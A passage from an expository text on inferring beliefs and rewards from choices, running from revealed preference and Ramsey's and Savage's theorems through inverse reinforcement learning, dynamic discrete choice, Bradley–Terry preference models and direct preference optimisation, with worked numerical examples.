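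Hammond complains that economists have reduced rationality to little more than consistency. Someone who consistently pursues what is worst for him would then count as rational, although "one should not minimize what it is rational to maximize". This is a fair complaint about the word "rational", but it matters less to an observer who only wants to know what someone is pursuing.

### The size of a violation and the power of a test

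Real purchases often violate GARP, and an observer may want to know by how much. In 1973 Afriat proposed an efficiency index for this. Choose a number e between 0 and 1, and count a purchase as preferred to another bundle only if that bundle cost at most e times what the buyer spent. Comparisons drop out as e falls, and the index is the highest e at which the remaining ones satisfy GARP. (Strictly, it is the least upper bound of the values that work.)

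In the rice and beans example, each rejected bundle cost €6 when the man spent €9. If e is above 2/3, each bundle still counts as strictly preferred to the other. At e = 2/3 the comparisons are no longer strict and GARP holds, so the index is 2/3. For some increasing utility function, then, each purchase was at least as good as anything costing up to two-thirds of what he spent. Loosely, his purchases are consistent if we allow him to waste up to a third of his money. A fully consistent buyer has an index of 1.

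A low index does not show why a person's choices are inconsistent. Dziewulski and colleagues mention a model in which people cannot distinguish bundles that are too similar, and this alone can produce an index below 1. The index also depends on the worst violation, so two bad purchases among a hundred sensible ones can lower it as much as a year of inconsistent purchases.

A high index may also mean little, because some sets of budgets give a buyer little chance to contradict himself. If his income rises while prices stay the same and he always spends his whole budget, his choices can't violate GARP, because he could never have afforded the later bundles earlier. In 1987 the economist Stephen Bronars proposed measuring the power of a test by the probability that someone who picks a point at random on each budget line would violate GARP.

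With the rice and beans budgets, a buyer who has €9 to spend each time violates GARP only if he takes more than 3 kilos of rice when rice is expensive and more than 3 kilos of beans when beans are expensive. He can afford up to 4.5 kilos of the expensive food, so a random choice exceeds 3 kilos one time in three. Both choices do so one time in nine, so the test's power is about 11%. A buyer choosing at random would pass eight times out of nine, so passing is weak evidence that a buyer is maximising anything. Laboratory experimenters increase the power by giving each person many budgets that cross.

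### Ramsey's method

Consistency among purchases is an even weaker requirement when the outcomes are uncertain. Dziewulski and colleagues give an example that amounts to a bet on a fair coin. For €2, a man can buy either a bet that pays €1 on heads or one that pays €2 on tails, and he buys the first. A single purchase cannot violate GARP, and an increasing utility function fits it if money on heads is worth enough to him. But if he wants money and thinks the coin is fair, he has chosen the worse bet. To conclude that he has made a mistake, an observer must know what he believes about the coin and assume that money is worth the same to him however it lands.

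The observer had to assume the walker's beliefs before she could infer how much he minded carrying an umbrella. In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey described a way to infer both beliefs and utilities from the choices of an agent that maximises expected utility.

She first looks for an event that the agent considers exactly as likely as not. It should be something he doesn't care about in itself, such as how a coin lands, which Ramsey called ethically neutral. Take two outcomes A and B, where he prefers A. She offers him a choice between "A if heads, B if tails" and "B if heads, A if tails". If he is indifferent and his probability for heads is p, then

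p × U(A) + (1 − p) × U(B) = p × U(B) + (1 − p) × U(A)

which simplifies to (2p − 1) × (U(A) − U(B)) = 0. Since he prefers A to B, p must be 1/2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* gives this derivation and mentions that it presupposes that his probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 1.

The observer can then use the coin to measure the walker's utilities. As before, let being dry without an umbrella be worth 10 to him and getting wet be worth 0. If he is indifferent between having damp shoes and tossing the coin to decide between those two outcomes, damp shoes are worth 5. An outcome he likes as much as a toss between damp shoes and being dry without an umbrella is worth 7.5. The observer can keep halving the gaps in this way to find the utility of being dry with an umbrella as precisely as she likes. Suppose it is 8.

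She can now measure what he believes about other events. She finds a best outcome b, a worst outcome w and a middling outcome m, such that he is indifferent between m for certain and a gamble that gives b if event E happens and w if it doesn't. Neth (2023), in *Non-Ideal Decision Theory*, gives the resulting formula:

P(E) = (U(m) − U(w)) / (U(b) − U(w))

If the walker does not mind one morning whether he takes his umbrella, his probability for dry weather is (8 − 0)/(10 − 0) = 80%, so he thinks there is a 20% chance of rain. If the forecast was 40%, the observer has discovered that the walker misheard it.

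The method requires outcomes at every gradation of value, and Neth objects that someone who distinguished only "good" from "bad" could still have beliefs. The observer must also offer the walker gambles that he would rarely meet on his way to work, so watching him from her window is not enough.

### Savage's theorem

Ramsey had sketched conditions under which an agent's choices fit expected utility. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage gave a full set of axioms and proved that they suffice, without having to begin with an event of probability 1/2. An act, in his framework, is a rule that assigns an outcome to every state the world might be in. If an agent's preferences among acts satisfy the axioms, they match the ranking by

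Σ P(s) × U(outcome of the act in s), summing over the states s

for a single probability function P and a utility function U that is unique apart from its zero and unit. (With infinitely many states, an integral replaces the sum.) Maximising expected utility is now a conclusion from conditions on preference, where Ramsey's measurements took it for granted.

Savage derived probabilities from comparisons between bets. If a man would rather bet on rain than on snow for the same prize, he considers rain more likely. Comparing rain with tosses of a coin he considers fair puts a number on that likelihood. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences, all equally likely. If he would rather bet on rain than on any 300 of these sequences, but would rather bet on 310 of them than on rain, his probability for rain is between about 29% and 30%. More tosses would narrow the range.

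| Axiom | What it requires | Its role |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering | He can compare any two acts, and his preferences do not run in circles | Rationality, though many dispute that he must be able to compare everything |
| Sure-thing principle | If two acts have the same outcome in some states, that shared outcome does not affect which he prefers | Rationality |
| State-independence | He ranks outcomes in the same order whatever the state | A restriction on tastes |
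| Outcome independence | Which event he would rather bet on does not depend on the prize | Rationality |
| Non-degeneracy | He prefers some outcome to another | Structure |
| Event richness | He can divide the possibilities into events as unlikely as the proof needs | Structure |

A seventh axiom extends the result to acts with infinitely many outcomes. The structural axioms serve to make the mathematics work, and someone who violates them need not be irrational. Neth mentions a Zen monk who is indifferent between all outcomes. The monk may well have beliefs about the weather, but no bet would reveal them. Similarly, someone who has never considered a thousand tosses of a coin is not reasoning badly. The assumption that preferences cover every act is also structural, since many of these acts are combinations that nobody could ever choose.

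Many people violate the sure-thing principle in a case devised by the economist Maurice Allais. They prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But they prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has utility 0, the first preference implies that 0.11 × U($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × U($5 million), and the second implies that it is smaller.

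Savage's theorem therefore assigns these people no probabilities, which seems too harsh, since they presumably used probabilities to reach their answers. Neth instead requires good order only among simple bets, which pay a better prize if an event happens and a worse one if it doesn't. The agent must like getting the better prize for certain at least as much as getting a chance of it, and adding the same extra way of winning to two bets must not reverse which he prefers. With a few further conditions, including event richness, these requirements yield a unique probability function. Someone with Allais's preferences can satisfy them, as can someone who cannot compare a career in medicine with one as a rock star, though a person who enjoys the thrill of gambling may not. The theorem yields only beliefs, so an observer who wants utilities still needs an assumption about how the agent weighs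 risks.

### Where belief ends and utility begins

Even if an agent satisfies all of Savage's axioms, an observer must still choose how to divide the agent's preferences into beliefs and utilities.

Suppose the walker is indifferent between €10 if it rains tomorrow and €10 if it stays dry. The obvious explanation is that he gives rain a probability of 1/2 and values money equally in both cases. But he would also be indifferent if he gave rain a probability of only 1/4 and valued money three times as much when it rains, perhaps because he would spend it on a taxi. The bet on rain would then be worth 1/4 × 3 = 3/4, and the bet against it 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

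Other bets will not separate the two explanations, because in each state only the product of probability and utility affects how he ranks acts. The observer can multiply his utilities in rain by any positive number, divide his probability of rain by the same number, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1, all without changing how he ranks any acts. Savage's state-independence axiom does not prevent this, because it requires only that he rank outcomes in the same order in rain and in sunshine, and he prefers more money to less in both. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* explains that Savage's probabilities are unique only on the implicit assumption that an outcome has the same utility in every state. An observer who reports a belief of 1/2 is relying on this assumption, which his choices do not establish.

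She can ignore this when predicting his bets, but not when advising him. Suppose a friend tells the walker that the forecast gives a 50% chance of rain, and he believes it. He will remain indifferent if his probability of rain was already 1/2, but will now want to bet on rain if it was 1/4.

One response is to describe outcomes more finely until their value is constant, so that "€10 and a wet walk home" is a different outcome from "€10 and a dry one". Savage blamed the trouble on using a "small world", a simplified model that leaves out detail. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2016), in *State-dependent utilities*, argue that the same problem remains, since the observer still has to choose which acts to treat as constant in value. For example, a trader might be indifferent between €30 if it rains and €30 if it doesn't, in a town where umbrellas sell for €30 in rain and €10 in dry weather.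 He must then be indifferent between one umbrella if it rains and three if it doesn't. An observer who assumes that euros have constant value will conclude that he gives rain a probability of 1/2. If she assumes instead that umbrellas have constant value, and that three are worth three times as much as one, she will conclude that it is 3/4.

Schervish and colleagues also prove that an observer can find unique probabilities and utilities without assuming that any prize has constant value, if she adds hypothetical acts in which a separate experiment determines both the prize and the state of the world. For example, the walker might imagine that a fair coin controls the weather, with rain on heads and sunshine on tails. He can choose to receive €10 on heads and nothing on tails, or the reverse. Rain has a probability of 1/2 either way, so his opinion about the weather does not affect his choice.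 If money is worth more to him in rain, he will choose the €10 on heads. Nobody can actually offer him this choice, so the observer must rely on what he says he would do.

She could also use evidence about his beliefs other than his bets. Suppose she saw him read a forecast of 50%. Dennett's rule of thumb is to credit people with the truths that their experience has made available, which here favours a belief of 1/2. Most of us probably do this in practice, but it requires a further assumption about how he forms beliefs.

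### Whether a utility that fits is one the agent has

Ramsey's and Savage's results are representation theorems. They show that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain conditions, it chooses exactly as some expected utility maximiser would, but they don't show that the agent is one. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, compare this to a bank machine, which we can represent as a human teller with a tireless work ethic.

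Meacham and Weisberg also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but does not change how he is disposed to act. He now wants Irene Adler to be in danger and thinks he knows how to bring it about, yet he keeps her safe. Because his choices have not changed, the theorem still wrongly assigns him his old utilities. One might object that such a mind is impossible, because a desire that never influences what someone does is not a desire. They reply that this is an extra assumption about how desire relates to action, which the theorem does not supply.

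The philosopher Lyle Zynda showed that the same preferences also fit beliefs that are not probabilities, combined with a different rule of choice. For instance, suppose an agent's confidence in each event is the square of the probability that Savage would assign, and the agent weights outcomes by the square root of its confidence. For a fair coin, its confidence would be 1/4 in heads and 1/4 in tails, which does not add up to 1, but it would make the same choices. Savage's probability function is therefore unique only if we assume that the agent's beliefs are probabilities and that it maximises expected utility.

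Zynda concluded that all these descriptions refer to the same state of mind. In Zynda's view, someone may really consider rain more likely than snow, but the numbers are our way of writing that down. Meacham and Weisberg object that a bare ranking leaves out how much more confident we are in one claim than in another. They use this difference to explain why nobody has to deliberate about whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, while choosing between Bush and Dick Cheney being an alien might take a moment. Neth is more sympathetic to Zynda and suggests that comparisons are psychologically real while numbers only represent them. On this view, "much more likely" could still have a meaning, since an agent who also ranks sequences of coin tosses can place many of them between one claim and the other. But it is doubtful that ordinary people have such detailed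 rankings.

Defenders of representation theorems could instead define utility as whatever number the theorem assigns. Meacham and Weisberg reply that we could then never advise anyone to maximise expected utility, because everyone with a utility function would already be doing so. Their example is a shopper who drives across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. Someone could say she especially loves large percentage discounts, but this would explain away her mistake, just as a love of driving explained away John's trip to Berlin.

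Many economists would not be troubled by this. Dekel and Lipman (2021) say that positive economic theory, which describes behaviour rather than giving advice, aims at prediction and understanding. A utility function can be useful for prediction even if it corresponds to nothing in the agent's head, as long as it keeps fitting new choices. Meacham and Weisberg object that even as an approximation, expected utility predicts human choices less well than rivals such as prospect theory, which allows for systematic distortions in how people weigh gains, losses and chances. This objection is about people, so it need not apply to a more consistent agent.

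Others have stopped relying on the theorems to describe minds. In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a note from 1929, Ramsey gave up the psychological reading of his own method and treated probability as a condition of consistency on the theory that we act to maximise expected utility. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, starts with the agent's probabilities and utilities and justifies a version of the expected utility rule from dominance, the principle that one should prefer an act that turns out better whatever happens. This avoids defining utility by choice, but it does not help an observer who does not yet know the agent's utilities.

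## Algorithms that infer rewards from behaviour

Ramsey's observer could offer the agent any gamble she liked. More often, an observer has only a record of what the agent did, and each action affected the situations the agent faced next. Inverse reinforcement learning uses such a record to infer a reward function for a Markov decision process. In the simplest versions, the observer knows the transition probabilities and the discount factor γ, and must assume a choice rule, which specifies how the agent selects its actions.

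A small example is enough to compare the choice rules. An agent moves between two places, L and R. At each step it receives the reward for its current place, r(L) or r(R), and then either stays or switches. The observer wants to infer the reward gap, r(R) − r(L).

### Agents that always choose a best action

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem to machine learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They began by assuming that the agent always takes a best action and that its reward depends only on the state. The agent then gets the present state's reward whatever it does, so Oh's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* leaves that reward out when comparing actions. An action is best if the states it leads to are worth at least as much, on average, as the states any other action leads to.

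Let P₁(s) be the list of probabilities of each next state if the agent takes its usual action in s, and Pₐ(s) the same list for another action a. The values V come from the reward through V = r + γP₁V, which gives V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹r, where I is the identity matrix. The agent's policy is therefore optimal exactly when

(P₁(s) − Pₐ(s)) (I − γP₁)⁻¹ r ≥ 0, for every state s and every other action a

The inequalities are linear in r, the only unknown, so linear programming can solve them even when there are many states.

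If the agent in the example always heads for R, both inequalities reduce to r(R) ≥ r(L). If it switches at every step, they reduce to r(R) ≥ r(L) and r(L) ≥ r(R), so the two rewards must be equal. An observer who could assign rewards to actions could instead say that the agent prefers switching, but Ng and Russell rule this out by restricting rewards to states.

A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies the inequalities, because each becomes 0 ≥ 0. Every policy is then optimal, including the one the agent follows. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) describes this solution as degenerate and of no practical use. Many other rewards usually also fit the behaviour, so the observer needs some way to choose among them.

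Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that best separates the agent's policy from the alternatives. In each state, take the margin by which the agent's action beats the next best one. Then

maximise (sum of the margins over all states) − λ × (sum of |r(s)| over all states)

subject to the inequalities above and a limit r_max on the size of any reward. The second term favours simple rewards that are zero in most states, and the observer chooses its weight λ.

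For the agent that always heads for R, the margin is r(R) − r(L) in both states. With λ = 1 and r_max = 1, the program returns r(R) = 1 and r(L) = −1, a gap of 2. With r_max = 10 the gap is 20, and with any λ above 2 the program returns zero for both. So the agent's behaviour determines which place it likes better, while λ and r_max determine the size of the gap. Knowing which place the agent prefers may be enough to imitate it, but the size of the gap does not measure how strong that preference is.

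Komanduru and Honorio instead require every margin to be at least 1 and look for the smallest reward that achieves this, which excludes the zero reward. They also consider an observer who must estimate the transition probabilities from data. If her estimates are poor, the reward she infers may not make the agent's policy optimal in the real environment. They prove that with n states and k actions, on the order of n² log(nk) samples are enough to avoid this with high probability, provided that some reward makes the agent's actions strictly best. She needs more samples if such a reward can achieve only a narrow margin.

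When there are too many states to list, the observer can describe each state by a few features, such as a driver's speed and distance from the car in front, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights θ. A policy's value is then the same weighted sum of its feature counts, which are the discounted amounts of each feature that it collects over time. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses this to avoid choosing a reward. A learner whose feature counts nearly match the expert's will do nearly as well as the expert by the expert's own reward, whatever the weights are. The paper's algorithm may never recover that reward, which doesn't matter if the goal is only a car that drives like the expert, but matters a lot if the goal is to learn what the expert cares about.

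### Room for mistakes

Suppose that, from either place, the agent goes to R nine times out of ten and to L the rest of the time. If it always takes a best action, both moves must be equally good in each place, so r(R) = r(L). The observer has to conclude that the agent is indifferent, even though it obviously prefers R.

She can relax the inequalities with slack variables, which measure how far the agent falls short. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, gives a version in which the agent's usual action should beat each alternative a by at least 1, less a slack ξ(s, a) ≥ 0:

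minimise ½ Σ θᵢ² + C × Σ ξ(s, a), subject to Q(s, usual action) ≥ Q(s, a) + 1 − ξ(s, a)

The constant C sets the penalty on slack. If C is large, the program fits the demonstrated behaviour wherever it can, while a small C allows violations in return for a simpler reward. The problem is convex, so standard software finds the best solution.

In the two-place example with γ = 0.9 and a separate weight for each place, C = 1 gives a reward gap of 1.11 and no slack, while C = 0.1 gives a gap of 0.36. The program takes one demonstrated action for each state, so the answer would be the same if the agent went to R 99% or 51% of the time instead of 90%.

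*Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) requires the expert's route to outscore each alternative by a margin that grows with the difference between the two routes. The margin is small for similar routes because a driver who takes the next street over has made almost the same choice. To fit the weights, the algorithm repeatedly finds the alternative that comes closest to beating the expert's route, after accounting for the margin, and adjusts the weights to lower that alternative's score relative to the expert's. Each step therefore takes about as much computation as planning one route.

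Rawat and Rust report an objection from Brian Ziebart and colleagues to all margin methods. These methods require one reward under which the demonstrated behaviour clearly beats the alternatives, but real demonstrations are noisy, and the features never include everything the expert cared about. A probabilistic choice rule can learn from an expert who chooses one option, for example, only 90% of the time.

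### Softmax choice over time

When an agent makes softmax choices in a Markov decision process, Q is still the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, but that value has to allow for the noise in later choices. The usual formula is

V(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ), summing over the available actions a

This replaces the value of the best action with a smooth version of the maximum, and together with the definition of Q it forms the soft Bellman equation. As σ approaches zero, V(s) approaches the ordinary maximum. A computer can solve the equation by starting from any guess at V and repeatedly computing Q and then V, because each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

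The two-place example can be solved by hand. The agent can reach the same two places from L as from R, so being in one rather than the other changes only the reward it gets now:

V(R) − V(L) = r(R) − r(L)

A move to R rather than L brings this difference one step later, so it is worth γ × (r(R) − r(L)) more. Under softmax choice, the difference between two Q values is σ times the logarithm of the odds. The agent chooses R with odds of 9 to 1, so

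γ × (r(R) − r(L)) = σ ln 9

With σ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the reward gap is 2.197/0.9, about 2.44. If γ is 0.5, the gap is about 4.39. An impatient agent gives less weight to where it will be at the next step, so it must like R much more to choose it as often. Doubling the noise scale would double either gap. The observed 90% fits all of these combinations equally well. Econometricians often assume the discount factor is known, and *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) follows the usual practice of setting the noise scale to 1 and measuring rewards in the resulting units.

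### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), keep a probability for every candidate reward instead of picking one. With a prior P(r), Bayes' rule gives

P(r | data) ∝ P(r) × Π exp(Q*(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q*(s, b)/σ)

where the product runs over the observed choices and Q* is the value of each action if the agent makes no mistakes afterwards.

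Suppose she considers reward gaps of 1, 2.44 and 4 equally likely, with σ = 1 and γ = 0.9, and then sees the agent go to R in 9 of 10 moves. The probabilities become about 18%, 53% and 29%. After 90 of 100 moves to R, the probability of 2.44 is over 99%. A method that returned only the best-fitting gap would give 2.44 both times, and she would not know that the other two gaps were still plausible after ten moves.

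An observer cannot list thousands of possible rewards, so Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm takes a random walk through them. At each step it proposes a small change to the reward, solves the decision process again to get Q*, and compares how probable the old and new rewards are. It always accepts a more probable reward and sometimes accepts a less probable one, so that it visits each region of rewards in proportion to its probability. The algorithm is slow because it solves the decision process at every step.

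*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) samples Q values instead of rewards. Computing Q values from a reward requires solving the whole planning problem, but computing a reward from Q values takes only one subtraction per action, of the discounted value of what comes next from Q. This makes each step fast enough that the algorithm can also compute the slope of the probability and use it to move towards likely rewards instead of wandering. The algorithm scales better than the 2007 one and also handles continuous states.

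Ramachandran and Amir's version of Bayesian IRL differs from the soft Bellman equation in that it uses Q*, so the agent may make a mistake now but plans as if all its later choices will be optimal. This makes no difference in the two-place example. But suppose an agent at a fork can go left, to a single road home, or right, to a junction with two roads home, and all three routes are equally good. Under the Bayesian formula, it goes left half the time, so it takes the left-hand route twice as often as either of the others. Rawat and Rust call this label bias. With the soft values (and σ = γ = 1), having two options adds ln 2 to the value of going right, so the agent goes right two times in three and takes each route with probability one third.

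The soft answer seems better if the three routes are really different. It is worse if the two right-hand "roads" are two lanes of the same road, because painting a line down the middle should not make the agent more likely to turn right.

### Matching features with maximum entropy

Ziebart and colleagues derived softmax choice in a different way in 2008 and 2010. They began with Abbeel and Ng's idea of matching the expert's feature counts. Many policies may match them, so they chose the one with the highest entropy, which spreads its choices most evenly. Rawat and Rust show that the solution is a softmax policy satisfying the soft Bellman equation, with a reward that is a weighted sum of the features. The weights θ are the Lagrange multipliers of the matching constraints. Each weight is roughly the reward per unit of a feature needed to make the policy collect as much of that feature as the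 expert does.

The algorithm starts from a guess at θ. It solves the soft Bellman equation for the policy, works out how much of each feature that policy would collect, and adjusts each weight by

θ ← θ + (step size) × (observed feature count − expected feature count)

It repeats this until the two counts match. In the example, the single feature is 1 in R and 0 in L, so its weight is the reward gap. With γ = 0.9, the agent's discounted count of later visits to R is 0.9 × (0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 8.1.

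| Trial reward gap | Expected count | Observed minus expected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| 2.44 | 8.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 8.8 | −0.7 |

The algorithm raises a gap of 0, which is too low, and lowers a gap of 4, which is too high.

The 2008 version measured the entropy of whole trajectories, which includes randomness from the world as well as from the agent's choices. Rawat and Rust explain that this biases the model towards representing agents as risk-seeking. The 2010 version counts only the randomness in the agent's choices. The two versions match when each action has only one possible result.

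The observer could also choose θ by maximum likelihood, which makes the agent's recorded actions as probable as possible. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that with unlimited data this gives the same answer as the entropy approach. With limited data the two can differ if chance affects where actions lead. Suppose a button takes the agent to R half the time, but in a short record it works seven times out of ten. Under feature matching, the lucky arrivals count as evidence that the agent likes R, while the maximum likelihood estimate depends only on whether the agent pressed the button. However, the search for θ by maximum likelihood can get stuck at a poor solution, which the entropy approach avoids because its problem is convex.

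Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show that the squared error in the weights, measured in the directions that affect behaviour, shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. This holds even if no reward in the observer's class explains the agent, but the estimate then approaches the best-fitting reward in the class, and more demonstrations only make the observer more certain of that reward.

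### Tastes the observer cannot see

Economists had already been using the same equations for two decades. In 1987 John Rust, extending Daniel McFadden's work on single choices, applied the economists' account of softmax, with its hidden influences on choice, to an agent that plans ahead. Economists call models of this kind dynamic discrete choice. With ε(a) for the hidden part of the payoff from action a, the agent always takes the action with the highest

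Q(s, a) + ε(a)

The hidden payoffs are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution with scale σ and an average of zero. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that this agent and one with a taste for entropy satisfy the same equations. For σ = 1, the proof turns on the probability that every action's total falls below some number x. Leaving aside a constant that fixes the average, this is the product

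Π exp(−exp(Q(s, a) − x)) = exp(−exp(−x) × Σ exp(Q(s, a)))

which is again a Gumbel distribution, now centred on log Σ exp(Q(s, a)). So the best available total is worth log Σ exp(Q(s, a)) on average, exactly as in the soft Bellman equation, and a similar calculation gives each action its softmax probability.

Now take an agent with no hidden payoffs that gets a bonus for unpredictability, equal to the entropy of its choice. It picks probabilities q(a) to maximise

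Σ q(a) Q(s, a) − Σ q(a) log q(a)

The maximum is reached when q(a) is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), and it is again log Σ exp(Q(s, a)). The two agents therefore have the same values and action probabilities, so no record of states and actions can distinguish them.

Like the walker who goes out some mornings without an umbrella, the agent may occasionally move to L by mistake or because of tastes the observer can't see. The entropy model adds a third possible explanation, that the agent likes to vary its behaviour, though Rawat and Rust find it unclear why anyone would want to.

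In the two-place example, the inferred reward gap is 2.44 whether the agent's moves to L are mistakes or reflect its tastes, but the difference matters to a helper. Suppose an assistant makes the agent go to R every time. At the moment of choice, R is worth about 2.2 (ln 9) more than L on average. If one move in ten was a slip, the assistant makes the agent better off by about 0.22 per step. If the agent was responding to hidden tastes, choosing freely was worth ln(10/9) more than always going to R, so the assistant makes it worse off by about 0.11 per step.

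Rust's model also requires the hidden payoffs at each step to be independent of those at earlier steps. A walker with a sore shoulder might leave his umbrella behind every day for a week, and an observer who treated each day as independent would overestimate how much he minds carrying it in general. Rawat and Rust acknowledge that the independence assumption is restrictive and that economists make it mainly to keep the computation manageable.

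### Estimating the economists' model

Rust's own method is the nested fixed-point algorithm. An outer loop tries values of the unknown parameters. For each set of values, an inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation and computes the probability of every recorded choice. The outer loop then adjusts the parameters to make the recorded choices more probable. In the two-place example, a trial gap of 1 implies that the agent goes to R only 71% of the time, so the algorithm would try a larger gap.

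The fast way to solve the soft Bellman equation in the inner loop takes a number of operations proportional to the cube of the number of states, so each round takes about a billion operations for a model with 1,000 states. If the state consists of six continuous quantities and the observer divides each into ten levels, there are a million states, and a round takes about 10¹⁸ operations.

V. Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller avoided this problem in 1993 with the conditional-choice-probability estimator. The observer estimates the agent's choice frequencies in later states from the record, so she does not have to solve for them. She then works out how much of each feature the agent will collect after each action if it keeps behaving as it has, adds a correction for the hidden payoffs it can expect, and fits the weights as in a model of a single choice.

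Going to R adds one visit to R at the next step, which counts as 0.9 after discounting, and doesn't affect later steps. The log odds of going to R are therefore 0.9 times the weight on R. Setting this equal to ln 9 gives a weight of 2.44 again, without solving the soft Bellman equation.

The drawback is that errors in the estimated frequencies carry over into the weights, and in a large model the agent may have visited some states only once or twice. In 2002, Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira proposed repeating the procedure, using each set of weights to compute better choice probabilities for the next round. Rawat and Rust report that if this converges, it is as precise as maximising the same likelihood by nested fixed point, and faster. They also describe a 2026 method by Oğuz and Bray that removes the inner loop and makes some estimates up to a thousand times faster.

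### Large problems and unknown transitions

The original maximum-entropy IRL has the same drawbacks and also requires the transition probabilities. A robot arm has too many positions to list, and often nobody can write down what its motors will do. In 2016 Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel replaced the weighted sum of features with a neural network and estimated the expected counts from sampled behaviour. They improved the policy only a little between changes to the reward, so they did not have to solve the whole problem each time.

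Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon took an adversarial approach in the same year, which they called generative adversarial imitation learning. They trained two models against each other. One, the discriminator D(s, a), estimates the probability that a state and action came from the expert and not from the learner. The other is the learner's policy, which earns a reward for choices that the discriminator mistakes for the expert's. Neither needs the transition probabilities, only samples of behaviour. The best possible discriminator is

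D(s, a) = d_E(s, a) / (d_E(s, a) + d_π(s, a))

where d_E and d_π are the discounted frequencies with which the expert and the learner visit that state and take that action. Once the learner imitates perfectly, D is 1/2 everywhere. The observer then has a good policy but no reward function. Before that point the discriminator does rank actions, but the ranking depends on how the training environment works and may be wrong in another.

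Justin Fu and colleagues modified the discriminator in 2018 so that a reward could be extracted from it. In their adversarial IRL, the discriminator compares exp(f) with the learner's own probability of the action, where

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The part g is meant to be the reward, and h accounts for the value of being in a good position. After successful training, f equals the logarithm of the expert's choice probability. In the two-place example, f is ln 0.9 for any move to R and ln 0.1 for any move to L. Comparing the two moves from the same place gives γ(h(R) − h(L)) = ln 9, so h is 2.44 higher at R than at L. Since f for a move to R is the same from both places, g must also be 2.44 higher at R, which is the correct difference in reward.

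The proof that this works assumes that each action has only one possible result in each state and that the reward depends only on the state. The example meets both conditions. A shopper who dislikes paying breaks the second, because her reward also depends on what she does. A change in h can then make up for an error in g.

Economists and computer scientists have recently been combining their methods. In 2025 Kang, Yoganarasimhan and others published GLADIUS, which learns Q with one neural network and the average value of the next state with another, then subtracts to get the reward. A record usually contains only one next state for each choice, so the squared difference between Q and what followed includes the luck of that one outcome as well as the error in Q. An observer who minimises this difference might distort Q to reduce the part due to luck, but the second network lets her subtract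 that part. She has to know the reward of one action in every state beforehand, such as zero for leaving a shop without buying.

The observer does not always need to find the true reward. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that she can use the logarithm of the agent's choice probabilities as a stand-in and still get the correct difference in value between any two policies in the same environment. For the agent that goes to R 90% of the time, with the true gap of 2.44 and γ = 0.9, always going to R is better than always going to L by 2.44 × (0.9 + 0.9² + …), about 22. With the stand-in, each move to R earns ln 9 more than a move to L, starting at once, so the difference is ln 9 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …), also about 22. If the environment changed, she would need more than the stand-in.

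They use this to put valid confidence intervals on such comparisons without assuming a simple form for the reward. Previously, economists could get intervals by assuming a formula with a few parameters, which might be wrong, while computer scientists could fit a flexible reward but generally without reliable intervals. The new intervals account for the uncertainty from limited data, but they still depend on the agent choosing according to the softmax rule.

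### Judgements between pairs

The observer can also ask people which of two things is better. Researchers who train language models on such judgements usually assume softmax choice, which for two options has a name of its own, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))/σ))

The predicted probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on u(A) − u(B). If raters prefer A to B 90% of the time, then u(A) − u(B) is ln 9, or about 2.2, when σ = 1. The calculation has no discount factor because the rater compares two finished answers and doesn't have to plan. If raters also prefer B to a third answer C 75% of the time, then u(B) − u(C) is ln 3. The model then predicts odds of 27 to 1 that a rater prefers A to C, or a probability of about 96%, which the researchers can check by asking raters to compare A and C.

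A rater's judgements and an expert's actions can both be evidence about the same reward. In *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues handle both in one framework and return to the linear programs that Ng and Russell started with.

Direct preference optimisation, a common way to train language models, skips the separate reward function. Dong gives its loss for a pair in which the rater preferred A:

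loss = log(1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)))), with u(y) = c × log(π(y)/π₀(y))

Here π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y, π₀(y) is that probability before this training, and c is a constant. The first part is minus the logarithm of the probability that A wins under the Bradley–Terry model. The second part defines an answer's utility by how much more likely the model has become to give it. If raters prefer A to B 90% of the time, fitting their choices with c = 0.1 requires raising the odds of A over B by a factor of 9¹⁰, about 3.5 billion. With c = 1, the required factor is 9.

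## Proofs of what can be recovered when the choice rule is assumed

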